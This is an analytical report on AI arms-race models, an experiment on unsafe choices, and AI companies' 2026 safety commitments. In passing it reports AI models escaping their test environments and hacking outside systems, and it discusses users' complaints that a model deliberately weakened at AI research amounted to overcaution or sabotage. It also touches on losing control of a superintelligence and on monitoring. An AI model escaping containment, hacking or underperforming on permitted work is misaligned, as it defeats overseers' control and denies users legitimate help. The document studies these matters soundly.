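Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They conclude that a race would then be self-defeating, because a rival that understood the stakes would have good reason to attack. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rival did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the race was so close that the rival expected to win. But if the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. A project with such large data centres is unlikely to stay secret, and a close race would leave no time for caution. Spying creates a similar problem, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and one that can't may use force.

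If the same assumption is right, losing control of the AI is also more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The AI would probably have to improve very quickly to give one country such a lead, and people would find it hardest to control while it was improving that fast. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

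The table compares three views of the choice. The scores show how good each outcome is for a state, and the scales differ between columns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstructed the case for racing before revising it.

| What the two states do | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 10 each |
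| One races alone | racer 4, other 0 | racer 3, other 0 | racer 2, other 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first column, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer that neither did. The last column is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. With the scores in that column, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

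That result depends heavily on scores that nobody has measured. If holding back alone scored −20 instead of 0, because it meant permanent domination, a state would need to be about 72% confident that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

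In the middle column, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need deterrence or an agreement to make restraint attractive. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to follow. They saw no real race in 2025, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and companies were publishing many of their models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

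These arguments are meant for people who expect AI to give a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI only to make a country richer and its army somewhat better can still want to stay ahead without giving China a reason to risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence.

In practice, that distinction is the weakest part of their argument. They think an agreement could work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence already sell frontier models to millions of customers, and use the profits and the data centres to develop new ones. An inspector could count the chips in such a data centre and still not know whether the company was improving a product or making a bid for dominance.

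## Models and an experiment on why rivals in a race cut safety

A company has to decide how much speed to give up for safety, whether it is improving a product or seeking dominance. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of what it will choose when rivals are close behind. The models can show which assumptions lead competitors to take risks that none of them wants, but they can't measure the danger, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

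### A lead as a safety margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and most papers on later models refer to it.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

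Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ on average. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore accepts second place as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

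The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would give the runner-up an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. At e = 1, with the same lead, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

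This supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, but only the lead over the nearest rival matters. With e = 0.5, an American company that is 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese developer but only 0.05 ahead of another American company can maintain a safety level of at most 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to e = 0.5, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

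| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and differ greatly. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

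In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't react to a rival just behind it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret, though they acknowledged that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Teams in the model choose a safety level once and never see what the others chose, so they can't reward a rival for being careful.

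### How much of the haste comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a shared limit. In the model, three companies divide their compute between research on stronger models, research on safety, and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months throughout.

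The risk of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which goes from 0 at the start of the race to 1 at the end. The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, and it grows with the speed of progress. S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Going slowly therefore adds months of exposure, but it also gives the companies more safety knowledge by the time the strongest models arrive. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, going slowly would only add danger.

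Speed also helps a company win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

Each month that a company saves is worth 2.75% to it, 0.25% because money now is better than money later and 2.5% because its chance of the prize improves. Its speed endangers all three companies, but it counts only its own possible loss, which is a third of the combined loss. The other two-thirds, which it ignores, is the hazard externality. The company therefore speeds up until a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

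Under a common rule, one of the three companies will win the prize whatever pace they all keep, so speed is worth only the 0.25%. The calculation also includes the danger to all three. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%, about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company would require.

To separate the two causes, Gan removed them one at a time.

| What drives the companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
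|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If the companies already count all the danger they create, removing the prize lowers the risk from 33% to 5.8%, which is 39% of the total. The average of the two shares is 65%. The prize's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every advantage of speed, including its better chance of the prize.

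The precise numbers deserve little confidence. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that half. The result therefore shows only that, if companies race that fast despite that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality can't explain it alone.

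With a starting risk of 25%, the prize's average share falls to 44%. The model stops fitting when the starting risk is below about 11.8%, because the companies would then spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, which is within that range, but the surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, so the figures are not directly comparable. The model also stops fitting if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed.

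The 69-month common rule would require companies to cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute almost at once. If compute doubles every six months, it grows nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by then that share would be more than all the compute they started with. Investors might not pay for such growth if they had to wait almost six years for the results. A rule that could delay the end by at most 12 months is easier to imagine, but it would leave a 47% risk.

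More safety spending would still leave a high risk if companies kept racing. If each racing company raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, it would also increase capability research to use the remaining 75%, and the risk would still be 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan expects no slowdown from the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, because it sets no limit on speed.

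Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule would, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies withhold some findings, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

### Whether rivals can slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace at the start and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a model in which two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while safety research can handle the most advanced AI model, but the danger grows as that model gets further ahead of the research.

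Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research can keep up with only half that speed. If both companies race at full speed, each company's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both kept to the safe pace. If only one races, its profits grow about 10 points faster. Assume for simplicity that any model beyond the safe level carries the same risk of disaster.

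- Below 5% a year, the companies race, because each gains more from growth than it loses from the danger.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off at the safe pace.
- Above 10%, racing for ever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

Greater danger can make competitors more careful without government involvement. Faster safety research also makes the safe pace easier to sustain, although a race remains possible. A disaster costs these companies only their future profits, so they would be easier to slow down if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

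Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can see only the models its rival has released can't tell at once whether the rival is cheating. With the numbers above and a danger of 7.5% a year, companies can still keep to the safe pace if cheating takes up to about six years to detect, but at 5.5% the limit is only about one year. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track progress inside the companies.

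This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result that information made things worse, because the two papers are about different information. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety, while one that sees a rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how good its unreleased models are, though it would be hard to avoid hinting at it.

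Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Racing to Ruin* that even information about a rival's conduct can backfire. In this version of the model, a company that stops can never restart, and each company suspects that the other may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, detecting somewhat faster that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

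Models differ on whether extreme danger ends a race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once a market is large enough, companies race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result, partly because the danger in their model depends only on the most advanced AI system. A leader that pauses therefore makes everyone safer until its rival catches up, whereas a company that leaves a crowded race changes little. The crowded race looks more realistic, since several American companies are close together and Chinese ones are some months behind.

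They also differ on whether one company can slow its rivals by being more careful itself. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to being more careful. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the company makes a smaller cut and the prize is small compared with the rest of its rivals' business, the rivals may even speed up.

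The models also differ on how extra competitors behave. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies and find that more companies means more spending on speed and more danger. In Gan's main case, where each company has its own compute, adding a fourth company raises research from 50% to the 95% limit and the risk from 75% to 81%. But if each new company also adds its own danger to the total, companies may do less research as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

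Limits on compute have mixed effects too. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer in a market with few companies, because each company can do more safety work. A government that wanted to reduce the danger by restricting chips would need to know whether the market had few companies or many.

### When the competitors are states

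Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments have different stakes from companies. A state may fear domination if it loses the race, whereas a company would lose money, so e in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be close to 1. It could exceed 1 if leaders would rather risk a disaster than see the other side win, a case the model leaves out. But a government that cares about its people would lose far more than future profits in a catastrophe, which should make it more careful. Which effect is stronger depends on whether its leaders fear the rival or the technology more.

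No one can impose a common rule on two governments the way a government can on its own companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that can agree to pause AI development only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. The country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the lead lasts longer than the gap alone suggests. American developers could therefore pause for longer than China's seven-month lag without losing their lead.

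The pause becomes riskier over time because compute keeps growing. Suppose a country would need 12 months to reach the frontier in secret with the chips it has today. If its compute doubles every six months, a secret project that starts a year into the pause has four times as many chips and needs only about three months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to notice and respond, which is why Gan says such agreements "have a clock". If the agreement also limited new chips, this time would shrink more slowly, but both countries would give up the ordinary benefits of more compute.

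States also know less about each other than companies in the same city do. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published a model of international technology races in which rivals differ in capability and have incomplete information about those differences. They examine how this uncertainty affects investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Washington and Beijing are closer to this position than to total ignorance or full knowledge, since each can see the other's released AI models but not the unreleased ones.

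Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines why the two governments are accelerating investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait. Tan explains the acceleration as a race to move first. A simpler explanation is that many officials don't believe the catastrophe is likely.

### What people did in an experimental race

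Experiments can test some of the behaviour these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, which left 338 in the main analysis. Each played the head of a company competing with one other company.

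In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

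A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything from the game. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. In the group with a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
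| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players did not behave as the original model predicted. Its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The researchers found no significant difference after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

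The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of losing the prize, so players in every group could play Unsafe occasionally with little risk.

The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the link may not be causal, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

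The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to move a player from choosing Unsafe 50% of the time to 57%. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

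The experiment also can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices, since every player had a rival. Volunteers playing for £2 may not behave like executives or ministers, who have advisers, laws and reputations to consider. Most importantly, careless players endangered only their own winnings.

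## AI companies' safety promises under competition in 2026

Some companies that build frontier models have made written safety promises. How they handled those promises in 2026 is more direct evidence of whether competition makes developers cut safety than an experiment with volunteers would be. The evidence is still imperfect, because a company's public reason for a decision may not be its main one.

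### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for avoiding catastrophes. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If its models became too capable for the safeguards in place, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. This promise did not depend on what other developers did.

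Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company separates its own plans from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if a model could help a well-funded team of experts make a weapon far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthropic plans to extend its existing safeguards to more of the ways such a team might use the model. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that the team would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether it used the model or stole it.

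Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. If one developer paused while the others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

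Developers rarely name competition so openly as their reason for weakening a safety promise. But Anthropic admitted in the same policy that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so competition had weakened a promise before it had made any particular model less safe. A company that finds a promise expensive can also use its rivals as an excuse to weaken it, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public by the end of June.

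Anthropic's appendix on competitors still promises to delay in some situations. These situations involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
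| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row makes company policy out of an idea from Armstrong and colleagues' model, that a developer with a lead can be more cautious. The table has no row for a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that kind of race, which is the kind people worry about most. The evidence Anthropic asks for would also be hard to get, since developers can't see each other's unreleased models.

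The new version did add some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Having to justify such decisions in writing may make the company less likely to take them, though it is allowed to redact parts of the public version.

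The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser promises speed up AI development, which then becomes a reason to loosen them further. This is a prediction about how other companies will respond, and Anthropic's decision alone can't confirm it.

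### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which raised the dropped promise again. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

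The Center charged that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed within six days, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

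The coalition's breadth is politically striking, but most of its members have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, and a few run other AI businesses. Their charge about the pause is accurate. Their claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, at least for this pledge, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in a public post on the day it took effect. Their claim that the company races to be first is an inference about its motives, and Anthropic disputes it.

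Anthropic came closest to replying ten days later, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* article about its break with the safety movement. A spokesperson said that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. In other words, Anthropic accepts that it competes but denies that competition must make AI less safe. The spokesperson did not explain how this fits with giving up a promise because of competitors.

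Dario Amodei went further on the day of the share sale. He promised that Anthropic would pace the work on its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). Taken literally, this is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. But it is only a speech, and it includes no procedure for deciding when a model is safe enough.

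Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that investors would pressure Anthropic if a safety decision hurt its share price. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company from such pressure, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Each co-founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, which would be a reason to hurry even if no foreign company were building AI.

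### A threshold with no pause attached

The model that Anthropic calls highly capable is also its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company worries about this threshold because faster AI research could bring on every other danger at once. In the February policy, reaching it obliges Anthropic to:

- start unusually ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
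- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff;
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are again much stricter than its own commitments. Under them, a developer should be able to argue that neither a hostile government nor its own chief executive could use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Neither the recommendations nor the commitments include an automatic pause.

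Anthropic revised the policy three more times in April and May. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed an effect that large from current models. Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

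Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic sold its shares as planned. A company that cared only about the sale might have preferred to announce the threshold later, although omitting important facts from a securities filing is legally risky. Anthropic based the announcement on its own progress and cited no competitor. The Center for AI Safety's charge fits this episode best, because the faster research that triggered a warning in the safety policy also gave investors a reason to buy the shares.

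The announcement also makes the first row of the table more relevant. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model soon, it meets one of the two conditions for delaying. The other is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, which Anthropic is unlikely to find with OpenAI so close.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

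President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties or limit on speed. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had escaped their test environments. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, it is stronger evidence of neglect than any change of policy is, but it does not show that the executives dismissed the warnings because of a competitor.

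Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a company that has passed its audits still gains as much as before from arriving first. Better safety may even encourage companies to go faster, much as better brakes let people drive faster. In Gan's main case, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their pace. But they raise the share of compute they spend on stronger models from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%, and the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

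The best defence of the accord is that three-quarters of the benefit remains. Gan accepts that audits can lower risk. Audits might also delay a dangerous release, because the companies have agreed to fix what their auditors find, but nobody can punish a company that releases the model anyway.

The accord may improve safety most at the weakest signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, and ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it works with outside testers. An external audit would therefore be a bigger change for xAI than for OpenAI. All three failing companies were behind the leaders, which is some evidence against the idea that safety is worst among the front-runners. The leaders may simply be able to afford more safety staff.

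According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". They disagreed about what should come next, and Amodei had already made a proposal.

### Proposals for a common pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leading company benefits from a limit that stops others from catching up, but by Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning it is also best placed to be careful, so we can't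 tell from his company's lead which motive Amodei had.

In November Altman called the competition between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", NPR reported. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. This resembles Anthropic's original policy, except that it would apply to all developers.

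Such a limit needs a measure of ability. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

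Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its AI became more dangerous.

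Kaplan's objections are about the measure, and a better measure might resolve them. Encouragingly, a competitor responded with data within four days. But an agreement would also need someone to check the figures, and neither company has bound itself to a limit.

Customers may object too. AP reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. If four companies agreed to hold back better models for a year, their subscribers would pay for worse ones during that time. Gan's common rule illustrates the problem because it sets the pace that maximises the companies' combined payoff without counting what customers would gain from better AI. However, the subscribers would have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives can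 praise one another's essays without making one.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought the work could go ahead without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such a law, along with steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

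### Products the companies held back

Developers sometimes accepted a commercial cost for safety. In the spring Anthropic withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds, but released a version of it four days before filing for its share sale, according to The Next Web. Critics can read the timing as a sign that investors mattered more than safety. But a company interested only in winning would have avoided the delay, which gave competitors time to catch up.

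Anthropic also made Claude Fable 5.2 worse at some AI research. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that a spokesperson confirmed this in November after users complained of sabotage. The weakened skills included writing kernels, the programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips. Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, was so annoyed that he built a tool to send his research to other companies' models. Anthropic lost business to rivals, which did the work it had declined to help with. This is a small-scale example of what Anthropic predicted in February would happen if one developer held back alone.

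OpenAI postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. It could wait because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay spared it some pressure from shareholders but did not slow its model development.

### Which rivals they meant

The companies barely mentioned foreign competitors in the reasons they gave. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise refers to other developers but names no country. Altman was talking about rivalry between the major developers. In September, Amodei cited "authoritarian powers" as a reason to build advanced AI at all, but he blamed commercial incentives for the dangerous haste. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, gave foreign competition more weight. He said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and global competitors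 than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Rivalry between states may have done more to weaken AI companies' bans on military use than to weaken their other promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped such bans between 2024 and 2026, though the money in defence contracts could also explain this.

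The American companies could have used some of their lead of several months over China to slow down together, but they had not agreed to do so by early December. They complained mostly about competition from one another, which suggests that China was not the main obstacle to caution.

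## Hacking and code-breaking abilities that companies keep restricted

Competition can also affect how much companies tell the public. This mattered more in 2026 because their models learned to break into well-defended networks and find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Most people associate this work with intelligence agencies like the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Few people would want a company to publish a working attack, but the secrecy that keeps it from criminals can also hide the company's progress from its competitors and from the officials who oversee it.

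### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, would use it to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Carvão (2026) called the restricted release a departure from how companies had released such models before.

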